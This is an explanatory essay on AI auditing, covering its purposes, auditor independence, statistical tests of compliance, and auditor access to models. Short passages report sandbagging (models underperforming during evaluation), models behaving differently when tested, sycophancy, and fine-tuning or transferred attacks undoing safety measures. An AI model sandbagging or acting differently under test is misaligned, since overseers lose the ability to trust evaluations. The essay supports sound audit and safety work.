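# What AI audits are for: compliance, checking claims, risk assessment, finding weaknesses, monitoring and public accountability

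## What an AI audit is and why anyone needs one

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, its development or its owner against stated criteria. The organisation being audited, called the auditee, may be the developer that builds the system or a deployer that uses it, such as an employer or a hospital. AI auditing borrows from older fields. Accountants audit company books to catch fraud, certifiers audit growers who want a fair-trade label, and software firms audit their own code for security holes. AI auditors have far fewer settled rules than auditors in these fields.

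The most important part of the definition is "stated criteria", because an examiner without a criterion can describe what a system does but cannot say whether it passed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as evaluation "relative to a set of predetermined criteria", and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sorts the possible criteria into technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing integrated AI systems, also requires an independent auditor, adherence to a standard or certification, and an evaluation of the whole system. Most of the audits it reviews fail this test because they lack an independent outside auditor, and more than 66% are concepts or proposals. The definition above is looser,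 since it allows an audit by the auditee's own staff if they work apart from the team that built the system.

The developer of a hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs may run the model inside it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items whose scores can be compared across models. Its engineers will run internal tests as they build, mostly to learn what to fix. The company may also publish a model card, a short description of the model's intended use, training and test results. An auditor instead starts with a criterion, such as a limit on how far selection rates for men and women may differ, gathers evidence about this tool in this use, and reports whether the tool meets the criterion.

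An auditor can use benchmark scores, internal tests and the model card as evidence, but they can't replace the audit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a high benchmark score does not imply that a model's users will do better at real tasks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) rate a model card as less informative than full documentation of training and testing.

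Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that in practice people use "audit", "impact assessment", "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. The criterion used in an audit report is therefore a better guide to the kind of work it describes than its title.

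### What the developer knows and others do not

Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking News Feed posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality material. Cen and Alur, who take the case from the Washington Post, date this discovery to 2019. A whistleblower told the public in 2021. For about two years, the company knew something important about its system that users, advertisers and regulators did not.

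The basic reason for audits is that developers know much more about their AI systems than the people who buy them or are affected by them. A developer holds the training data, the logs, the bad test results and the record of who objected to the release. A buyer typically has a sales document and perhaps a trial account. A rejected job applicant knows only the outcome, and may not know that software read the application.

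The developer also has reasons to be selective about what it discloses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. The paper argues that this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A developer that runs twenty tests and publishes only the eighteen that went well can mislead outsiders without stating anything false. According to Casper and colleagues, at the start of 2024 developers did most evaluation of proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and outcomes selectively.

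Unequal information distorts the market too. Suppose two vendors both advertise a CV-ranking tool as "tested for bias", but one spent half a million dollars on testing and the other spent only an afternoon. The buyer can't tell which tool was tested more thoroughly and won't pay extra for it, so the careful vendor bears a cost its rival avoids. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in markets for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. An audit that buyers trust would show them the difference.

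Another, less adversarial reason for audits is that developers miss things. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test AI models, have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that making companies publish what they know isn't enough on its own to fix unequal information, at least for frontier systems. Some details should stay secret. A full account of how a model's safeguards work helps people who want to break them, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats for that reason. Much of the rest takes expert judgement to interpret. Published information also tends to cover public products, but a company may use a dangerous system only internally. Finally, outsiders have no particular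 reason to believe a company's assessment of itself.

They instead propose an arrangement that other industries already use, in which an independent expert sees the confidential material under strict terms and publishes a conclusion. Companies accept this from financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (people whom a company pays to break into its own computers). Casper and colleagues similarly argue that, for security, an audit is a middle option between total secrecy, which prevents scrutiny, and releasing everything, which gives anyone access to systems that can be misused.

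This is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone. But an audit leaves the public trusting an auditor instead of the company, so its value depends heavily on who the auditor is and what they have agreed to examine.

### Three purposes in the car industry

Cen and Alur compare AI with the American car industry, where audits serve three purposes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration audits manufacturers for compliance with federal safety standards. Manufacturers must also disclose each vehicle's fuel economy; they verify the figure themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits it. Finally, outside auditors test the advertising claims manufacturers make to get ahead of competitors, which gives buyers some reason to believe those claims.

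An auditor can ask three separate questions about a car: whether it is legal to sell, whether its official mileage figure is right, and whether its advertisement is true. The answers are independent. A car that meets every crash rule can still get fewer miles per gallon than its label states, and an auditor who checked only the brakes could not tell whether it does.

The comparison holds less well for measurement. Miles and gallons are settled units, but nobody has an equally settled unit for the fairness of a hiring tool or the safety of a chatbot. A car's design also mostly stays the same after it leaves the factory, while developers keep changing AI systems after sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

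### Six purposes, six questions

AI audits serve at least six purposes. The hypothetical CV-ranking tool could be the subject of any of them.

| Purpose | Question for the auditor | The CV-ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing compliance | Does the system, or its owner, meet a given rule? | Does the employer's use of the tool satisfy discrimination law? |
| Checking a claim | Is what the developer says about the system true? | The vendor advertises that top-ranked applicants stay longer in the job. Do they? |
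| Assessing risk | What harm could follow from release or wider use, and how much of that risk remains after safeguards? | What happens to an applicant whom the tool ranks low if every employer in the trade buys it? |
| Finding weaknesses | How can someone make the system fail? | Can an applicant reach the top of the list by hiding text in a CV? |
| Monitoring use | Does the system still behave acceptably in real conditions? | Do the rankings shift after an update, or when different people start to apply? |
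| Public accountability | What has the system done to people, and who must answer for it? | Whom did the tool wrongly turn away, and what can they do about it? |

These purposes overlap in practice, and the same red-teaming exercise might serve a risk assessment or a search for weaknesses. Even so, Bogen shows why the organiser has to choose one aim. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to explore. A test of one particular safeguard may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol, and a team set up for one of these tasks will probably do the other badly.

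Other lists group these purposes differently. Cen and Alur, for example, give five reasons for an audit: to check compliance with regulations, to certify a system against a standard, to verify designers' claims, to monitor an organisation's internal practices, and to find vulnerabilities. They list certification separately, while the table puts it under compliance if the standard is compulsory and under claims if it is voluntary. Their monitoring entry is more about the organisation than the system in use. They also discuss risk assessment before release and audits by journalists, but they treat these as questions of when an audit happens and who performs it.

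*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives a shorter list: better internal processes, assurance for outsiders and the validation of claims. It also distinguishes checking a system against its developer's claims from judging it by independent criteria. Checking claims is better suited to a yes-or-no finding, and US consumer-protection law often provides a remedy when a claim is false. But auditors have little to check if the developer makes few claims.

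In an appendix, Casper and colleagues list six motivations for external audits: identifying problems, incentivising responsible development, increasing transparency, enabling technical fixes, balancing transparency with security, and giving responsible developers more credibility. Most of these are benefits people hope an audit will bring. They explain why someone might pay for one, but a goal such as "increasing transparency" doesn't specify what an auditor should measure, and a list of questions is more useful for that.

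The reasons given for auditing also depend on who lists them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise. These aims are all useful to a developer, but they don't include holding the developer publicly accountable.

### Who audits, and when

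Auditors fall into three groups by their relationship to the auditee. An internal auditor is an employee who works separately from the team that built the system. A hired auditor comes from outside and works under a contract that usually fixes the audit's scope. An outside investigator is a regulator, journalist, researcher or campaign group that the auditee has not hired and may not know about.

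Auditors with more independence tend to have less access. An internal auditor can see nearly everything, early enough for the developer to change the design. But outsiders seldom see the results, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that they don't regard internal audits as credible or independent. An outside investigator can publish without asking permission but may have no more access than an ordinary user. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) adds that people with no tie to a company may also lack the means to check whether the data it provides are accurate. A hired auditor falls between the two, with independence and access that depend heavily on the contract.

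The phrase "third-party audit" obscures this difference. Cen and Alur use "third-party" only for auditors the auditee has not hired. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, do the same and call an auditor under contract "second-party", though they concede the line is not always clear. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent auditors whom the auditee may well be paying, and laws often follow that usage. A company can therefore truthfully announce a third-party audit by a firm that it selected, pays and has bound to confidentiality. Readers need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

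An audit before release can still change the design or stop the launch, but the auditor has to guess how people will use the system. An audit after release can draw on real outcomes, but some people may already have been harmed by then. Some auditors repeat their audits at intervals because systems and their users change. Others investigate what went wrong after an incident, and they depend on whatever records the auditee kept.

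### The sceptics' case

The main worry about AI audits is that a bad one may be worse than none. Bogen fears "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence", where a company or a legislature can point to an audit and everyone relaxes, even though nobody has looked for the serious problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) goes further, warning that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

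Casper and colleagues describe how audits could gradually get weaker. When auditees pay and no agreed standard exists, a company can shop around for a lenient opinion, and strict auditors lose business to lax ones. Finance has agreed standards but still had the Enron and Wirecard scandals. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, cite both failures and financial auditing's "expectations gap". The public takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

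Honest auditors can make mistakes too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common technique in which the auditor slightly alters test questions to see whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. They audited their own work on two models and five safety benchmarks and demonstrated five kinds of failure in the testing process, any of which could produce a conclusion without being detectable in the reported numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their results, none qualified as confirmatory. This small case study shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

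Supporters accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards, and that auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But waiting for standards has a drawback, because people are using the systems now. NTIA expected standards to lag behind the need, in which case auditors would have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods. Standards might not solve the problem either. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, some of whom wanted standards for consistency, while others had found that standards limit what an auditor examines in practice.

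In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a voluntary agreement with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement also gives the companies until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor may start work before those standards exist. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

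## Turning a purpose into a question that evidence can answer

An auditor who starts work before any standard exists must still decide what counts as passing and how much evidence is enough to show it. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether data are strong enough to reject a starting assumption. The mathematics is old and fairly simple, and the method helps someone commissioning an audit mainly by making explicit the choices that contracts, and sometimes laws, leave unspecified.

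### A requirement and four choices

In this framework the AI system is a function f, which takes an input such as a CV and returns an output such as a score. Cen and Alur write the requirement as a second function, g, which takes the whole system and returns one number. The system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. Usually g measures how far the system is over some limit, so a negative value means the system is below the limit.

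Suppose a rule allows the hypothetical CV-ranking tool to shortlist men and women at rates that differ by at most five percentage points. Then

g(f) = |rate for men − rate for women| − 0.05

If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 27% of women, g(f) is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the tool complies. If it shortlists 32% of men and 25% of women, g(f) is 0.07 − 0.05 = +0.02, so it doesn't comply.

The auditor can't observe g(f) directly, because those rates cover every applicant the tool might process and the auditor sees only some of them. To reach a verdict from a sample, the auditor has to choose what evidence to use, what decision rule to apply, how much error to tolerate and what to assume about how the evidence arose.

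With black-box access, the evidence is a batch of inputs and their outputs. With more access, it may also include the employer's records or the inside of the model. The decision rule turns this evidence into a verdict, for instance "fail the tool if the gap in the sample is above eight points". Any such rule will sometimes fail a system that meets the criterion (a false positive) and sometimes pass one that doesn't (a false negative). Making one error rarer makes the other more common unless the auditor collects more evidence. The usual practice is to cap the rate of one error, often at 5%, and choose the rule that makes the other as rare as possible.

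An audit's statistical assumptions are easy to overlook, and they can reverse its result. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined the regressions that auditors use to check whether insurance prices depend on race. The textbook margin of error for a regression assumes random noise in the prices, but a pricing algorithm has none, since the same customer profile always gets the same quote. Using quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, they tested for proxy discrimination, where a seemingly neutral variable stands in for race. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers. With the same quotes, their corrected formula found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to cross their threshold. Because the data described zip codes rather than individual customers, they offer this as an illustration, not a verdict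 on any insurer.

### Who has to prove what

The auditor also needs a starting assumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes compliance (g(f) ≤ 0), the system passes unless the evidence shows a breach, so the burden of proof falls on the auditor or the regulator behind the audit. If the auditor presumes non-compliance (g(f) > 0), the system does not pass until the evidence shows that it is within the limit, so the burden falls on the auditee. The 5% cap limits the risk of failing a compliant system in the first case and of passing a non-compliant one in the second.

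Huang and Hooker argue that a regulator's audit should put the burden of proof on the firm. They borrow equivalence testing from drug regulation, where a company has to show that two medicines are close enough in effect and can't just point out that nobody has found a difference. That seems right where the firm holds nearly all the data. It is less obviously right when a journalist wants to accuse a company of breaking the law, or a regulator wants to fine it. Cen and Alur accept that who should bear the burden may vary with the context.

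A regulator can also use both presumptions in turn, as in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on groundwater near waste sites. At first, inspectors presume that a site isn't leaking until monitoring data show otherwise. Once contamination exceeds the standard and a clean-up begins, they presume that the site is contaminated until the data show levels significantly below the standard. An AI regulator could treat a system with a record of breaches in the same way.

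The presumption affects how much data the auditor will get. If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditee has a reason to withhold data, because the auditor can't reject the presumption without it. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, an auditee that wants to pass has to supply enough evidence to reject that presumption. Cen and Alur see the incentive to withhold data in New York City's hiring law, which calls for "statistically significant" audits without naming the presumption. Also, under a presumption of compliance, no amount of data can produce a statistically significant finding that an employer complies.

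### Three harmful answers in 500

Suppose a hospital requires that at most 1% of a chatbot's answers be harmful. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers in typical use. The chatbot f meets the requirement if g(f) = p − 0.01 is at most zero. The auditor puts 500 randomly chosen questions to the chatbot and finds three harmful answers, a rate of 0.6%. That is below the limit, but in a sample of this size, it could occur even if the true rate were above 1%.

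An auditor who presumes that the chatbot complies checks whether three failures in 500 are surprisingly many. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would average five failures in 500 and would produce three or more about 88% of the time. The result is consistent with compliance, so the auditor reports "no breach shown".

An auditor who presumes non-compliance checks whether three failures are surprisingly few. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the chances of zero, one, two and three failures are

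0.007 + 0.033 + 0.084 + 0.140 ≈ 0.26

A chatbot exactly at the limit would therefore do this well about 26% of the time, far above the 5% that the auditor tolerates, so the auditor reports "compliance not shown". *Available Guardrails* (2026) proves that this calculation is equivalent to finding the highest error rate compatible with the data and checking whether it is below the limit. For three failures in 500, that highest rate is about 1.5%, so the hospital can't rule out that the chatbot's error rate is one and a half times the limit.

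The same arithmetic gives the verdict for every possible count:

| Harmful answers in 500 | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes non-compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | No breach shown | Compliance shown |
| 2 to 9 | No breach shown | Compliance not shown |
| 10 or more | Breach shown | Compliance not shown |

If there are between two and nine failures, the evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so whoever chose the presumption in effect decided the verdict. Huang and Hooker recommend that auditors report this openly. They allow three outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient information, which doesn't count as a pass.

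An auditee might hold data back because an auditor who presumes compliance is less likely to detect a breach with fewer answers. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 3%, three times the limit. With 500 answers, the auditor will detect the breach about 93% of the time. With only 50, the auditor needs at least three failures to show a breach and will detect it about 19% of the time.

### 299 tests without a failure

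An auditor needs the fewest tests to show compliance when none of them fail. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance that n independent tests all pass is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. "95% confidence" means that a system at or over the limit would pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the system is safe. The auditor needs 473 tests in total if one fails and 773 if three fail, so the hospital's auditor ran far too few.

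Rarer harms need many more tests. Kaur calculates that a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean tests and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. A quick approximation is that n clean tests put the rate below 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this to a limit of one failure in a billion, which takes roughly three billion runs, too many for anyone to show by random testing alone that a catastrophic failure is that rare.

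An auditee should also know that 299 tests is the minimum, and that a good system can easily fail an audit that small. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the hospital allows, would pass all 299 tests only about 22% of the time. *Available Guardrails* calls this probability the certificate's "availability" and recommends calculating it before testing starts. With 2,000 tests, the auditor can allow up to 12 failures, and the same chatbot would pass the audit about 79% of the time.

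The choice of 5% is also arbitrary. Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and initially thinks safe and unsafe are equally likely, the test results must shift the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 0.5% harm rate from a 1% rate to that standard takes 915 tests with no harmful results.

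These figures all assume that the tests are independent. But test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a system that handles one variant will probably handle the next. If 500 prompts come from 20 templates with 25 variants each, and results within each template have a modest correlation of 0.1, the prompts are about as informative as 147 independent ones, by the correction Kaur uses.

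The auditor must also choose the right unit to count, such as prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, so the share of responses that were harmful matters to them, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

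Finally, the auditor should draw the tests, or at least see every batch. A presumption of non-compliance encourages an auditee to hand over data, but mainly data that makes it look good. A company whose system has a true failure rate of exactly 1% could run 20 separate batches of 299 tests and have about a 64% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to submit.

### Averages, worst cases and conduct

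The hospital's limit concerns an average over typical use. An auditor might instead look for a worst case, meaning any input that produces an unacceptable output, or judge how an organisation behaved, such as whether it investigated complaints. People can use the same word for different forms of question. Calling a hiring tool "fair" may mean that it selects two groups at similar rates, which is a question about averages. It may also mean that the tool never treats two similar applicants very differently. Cen and Alur write this second condition as a maximum over all pairs of people, so a single pair treated too differently breaches it.

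A good average result is weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers a dangerous answer. The chance that 500 random prompts include it is about one in 2,000, so the auditor would almost certainly report no problems. But an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. An auditor investigating the worst case needs only one reproducible failure to show that the system can fail. If the auditor finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search.

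A search for a system's worst failures can't measure its average performance. If testers break a chatbot in 40 of 50 attempts, the 80% rate depends on their skill and choice of targets as much as on the chatbot, and ordinary users may almost never see such a failure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study searches in which the auditor picks each test based on earlier results. They conclude that such tests can't estimate average performance, and that passing them certifies the system as robust only if the search was strong enough to find an existing weakness. When they simulated a system with a planted weakness in chemistry questions, search strategies fixed in advance often missed it, so the system passed.

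Zhou and colleagues set a criterion between the average and the worst case. They look for any group making up at least 5% of inputs on which the system falls below a threshold. In one experiment, they audited a language-model tool that extracts facts such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories of fact, so a hospital relying on the average would not have known which categories to distrust.

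Developers often report results on public sets of attack prompts, but these results don't answer either form of question well. Kaur compared two such sets with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, prompts within the sets scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries, so a clean result on these sets is weak evidence about ordinary use. Testing on them isn't an exhaustive search for failures either. It is also unknown whether the prompts resemble what real attackers type, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

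To answer a question about a company's conduct, the auditor needs documents, dates and people to interview. Good conduct doesn't guarantee a good system. Cen and Alur point out that developers can follow the same training procedure with the same data and still get models that behave differently. A company may also have tested diligently and missed something. Conversely, a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.1% may come from a company that never measured that rate and was lucky, which matters if the next version is worse.

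Each purpose tends to call for particular kinds of question. Testing compliance can involve any of them, depending on how the rule is worded. Most advertised claims are about averages, though "cannot be jailbroken" is a claim about the worst case. A risk assessor needs to ask about both averages and worst cases, because a common minor harm and a rare disaster can each be a reason not to release a system. Finding weaknesses means searching for worst cases, while monitoring mostly tracks how averages change over time. Holding an owner to account usually requires asking how the owner acted and what happened to particular people.

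| Purpose | Question | Criterion | Evidence | Timing | Reader of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing compliance | Is the rate, gap or procedure within the rule? | The text of the rule | Records of real decisions, random tests, documents | Before use and at the intervals the law sets | Regulator |
| Checking a claim | Is the stated figure true for the users it describes? | The developer's own statement | A fresh sample of those users or their tasks | Before purchase, or when someone disputes the claim | Buyers, consumer-protection agencies |
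| Assessing risk | How often and how badly could the system do harm, with safeguards on? | A limit on residual risk | Harm rates, results of attacks, expert judgement | Before release or wider use | Whoever decides on release |
| Finding weaknesses | Does any input make the system fail? | A list of unacceptable outcomes | Reproducible failures and a log of what testers tried | Before release and after major changes | Engineers who can fix the system |
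| Monitoring use | Is the rate on real traffic still acceptable? | A baseline and an alarm level | Usage logs, complaints, incident reports | Throughout use | Deployer, developer, regulator |
| Public accountability | What did the owner know and do, and whom did the system harm? | The owner's legal and public duties | Internal documents, testimony, individual cases | After harm or a credible suspicion of it | The public, courts, legislators |

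### What the framework leaves out

The framework requires a g, but nobody has written one for many of the things people worry about. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) contrast fairness, for which regulators have specified some tests, with safety, where much research relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". They expect that workable definitions will have to be field-specific, as they already are in environmental and financial law. A developer can also dispute which uses an audit should count. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who used it in a way its developer warned against, the auditor has to decide whether to include that case in the sample.

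The hospital example had the same problem with the word "harmful". Someone had to read 500 answers and decide that three were harmful. The auditor would have shown a breach if a stricter reader had marked ten, and could have shown compliance if a more lenient reader had marked one. No formula can determine which reader is right, and agreeing on written grading instructions beforehand probably matters more than choosing between 299 tests and 500.

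People can still disagree about fairness when the criteria are precise. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts, critics and the developer used different definitions of fairness and reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Huang and Hooker note that a system generally can't satisfy several standard definitions at once if the outcome it predicts is more common in some groups than in others. Choosing among the definitions is a decision about values, and the auditor should rarely make it alone.

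The value of g(f) also doesn't reflect intent. Two employers might use CV tools with the same gap between men and women, where one employer is unaware of the gap and the other has seen the figures and carried on. The value of g(f) is the same for both. Much of US law treats these cases differently, as Cen and Alur acknowledge, but an auditor can't distinguish them by querying the tool. An auditor who needs to establish intent will have to ask for emails and meeting records.

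A verdict about rates also doesn't provide a remedy. A rejected applicant can't learn from it whether the tool treated her wrongly. For that, Cen and Alur suggest a more local audit, in which the auditor might change one detail of her application, such as her recorded race, and see whether the recommendation changes. The regulator can't learn from a verdict about rates what to do next, either. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies have removed people's data from trained models, uses hypothesis tests for the inspections and leaves penalties to a separate enforcement stage.

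A penalty gives the company a reason to act but doesn't show where the fault is. Huang and Hooker therefore add a diagnostic step to their insurance audits. When an insurer fails the test, the auditor repeats it within risk levels and regions and looks for the variable driving the price gap. The insurer can then remove or recalibrate that variable.

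## Choosing the auditor and agreeing on access

An auditor looking for the variable behind a price gap needs data that the insurer may not want to share. Anyone commissioning an audit therefore has to choose the auditor and agree on what the auditor may see before the work starts. A company that controls both decisions can strongly influence the result without falsifying anything.

### What each kind of access can show

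The same data and training procedure can produce models that behave differently. Cen and Alur therefore think that data and training methods can provide clues about a model's behaviour, but that only tests of the trained model can support firm conclusions.

| What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Illegal, private or hateful content; groups that are missing or over-represented | How the finished model treats anyone |
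| Training procedure | What the developer rewarded and which shortcuts it took | Whether those choices caused harm |
| Architecture without weights | What goes in, what comes out and which steps lie between | How any step behaves |
| Black-box queries | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses | Why it responds that way, or how it responds to inputs nobody tried |
| Output probabilities | How close the system came to a different answer | What produced the probabilities |
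| Weights | Hidden abilities, and failures that ordinary queries miss | What the developer knew or intended |
| Staff interviews | How people made decisions in practice | Whether their accounts are accurate |
| Internal records | What the company knew, when, and who decided | Anything that staff didn't write down or the company held back |

Some of the clues are valuable. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. An auditor who saw Facebook's ranking formula in 2017 could have questioned the weight it gave to emoji reactions long before the company's data scientists found the problem.

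Auditors learn less from the architecture. When X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system without the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), readers could see that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, but not how the system would treat a particular post. For the hypothetical CV-ranking tool, the structure might show that the software first sorts applicants into job categories and then scores them within each category. An auditor who knew this would check whether the first step sends women towards lower-paid jobs, which a comparison of scores within categories would miss.

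With black-box access, the auditor can test made-up applications as well as real ones, for example by submitting the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Output probabilities, a common form of grey-box access, can also show whether the tool put a rejected applicant just below the cut-off or far below it, which the rejection alone doesn't reveal.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use this to guide a search for failures. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. If a few examples are enough to bring back a dangerous ability, the developer had suppressed it without removing it. This matters when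 deciding whether to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

An auditor examining a developer's conduct should ask for both interviews and records, because a policy document may describe a release process that nobody follows. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read release checklists and decision records and then ask staff how decisions really get made. An auditor also has reason to ask for code and documentation, because a developer may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor who has to rediscover them could run out of time.

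Contracts should list each of these items, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Casper and colleagues use "white-box access" for access that includes the weights and the right to fine-tune, and "outside-the-box access" for access to source code, training data and documents. Cen and Alur use "white-box" for access that includes the source code and training procedure but usually not the data.

### Is black-box access enough?

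Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, while Casper and colleagues conclude that such access is insufficient for a rigorous one. These conclusions are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough for every audit, as Cen and Alur themselves say. But they give quite different impressions of what access an auditor should ask for.

Cen and Alur's case for queries is mostly practical. Queries give evidence about the actual system under audit, expose few trade secrets, and let the auditor try situations that haven't happened yet. The same test works on competing products and still works after a developer replaces the model, so a regulator can run it cheaply and often. They also think this kind of test works better on AI than on people. A firm's recruiters can't read thousands of invented CVs, and they may hide their real preferences from an auditor.

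Casper and colleagues reply that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a response. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request because its developer trained it to, or because a separate filter blocked the answer. The auditor can't tell which from the refusal, and the difference matters because someone who steals the model may be able to run it without the filter. Asking the chatbot isn't much use either, since language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

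They also point out that much successful black-box testing depends on white-box work on other models. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the internals of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor with the closed model's weights could search for attacks on it directly.

One of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and compare them, but one with access to its internals can train a simple classifier to detect the user's stated politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't using that information. This would be better evidence than any number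 of sample conversations. However, the classifier might also fail because the auditor chose a poor one, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

Much of the disagreement over access goes away once someone names the purpose of the audit. If a rule limits the gap between men's and women's selection rates, the auditor needs the tool's outputs and a realistic sample of applicants, and the weights would add very little. Cen and Alur reach this conclusion about New York City's hiring law, which concerns outcomes rather than how the tool produces them. If the question is whether any prompt can get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, Casper and colleagues are right to call for access to the model's internals, because a search that uses them is more likely to find a rare failure. If the question is whether managers ignored a warning, the auditor needs their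 emails.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust black-box results. Cen and Alur write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is reasonable for a simple CV ranker, provided the auditor queries the version that employers use. But a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem. A frontier model may also behave differently in a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use model internals to look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during evaluation.

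Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add more when the question requires it, partly because a regulator can't design a new procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues would instead match access to the scrutiny wanted and have every auditor publish what access they had. Cen and Alur's approach seems sensible for a hiring tool. But with a frontier model that might help someone make a weapon, the auditor shouldn't have to justify getting more access, because they may not know what to ask for until they have seen more.

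Developers have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

### Giving access without leaking secrets

The best objection to giving auditors deeper access is that secrets could leak. A competitor could use the training methods, and a criminal could use the weights. The risk is real. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, which gave access to publicly available models. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers later probed its public-facing infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

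Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. A developer can let auditors run their own analyses on the model remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, which they use to write tests that the developer then runs on the real model. The access needs careful design, because an auditor who can see certain products of weights and internal activity might be able to reconstruct the weights.

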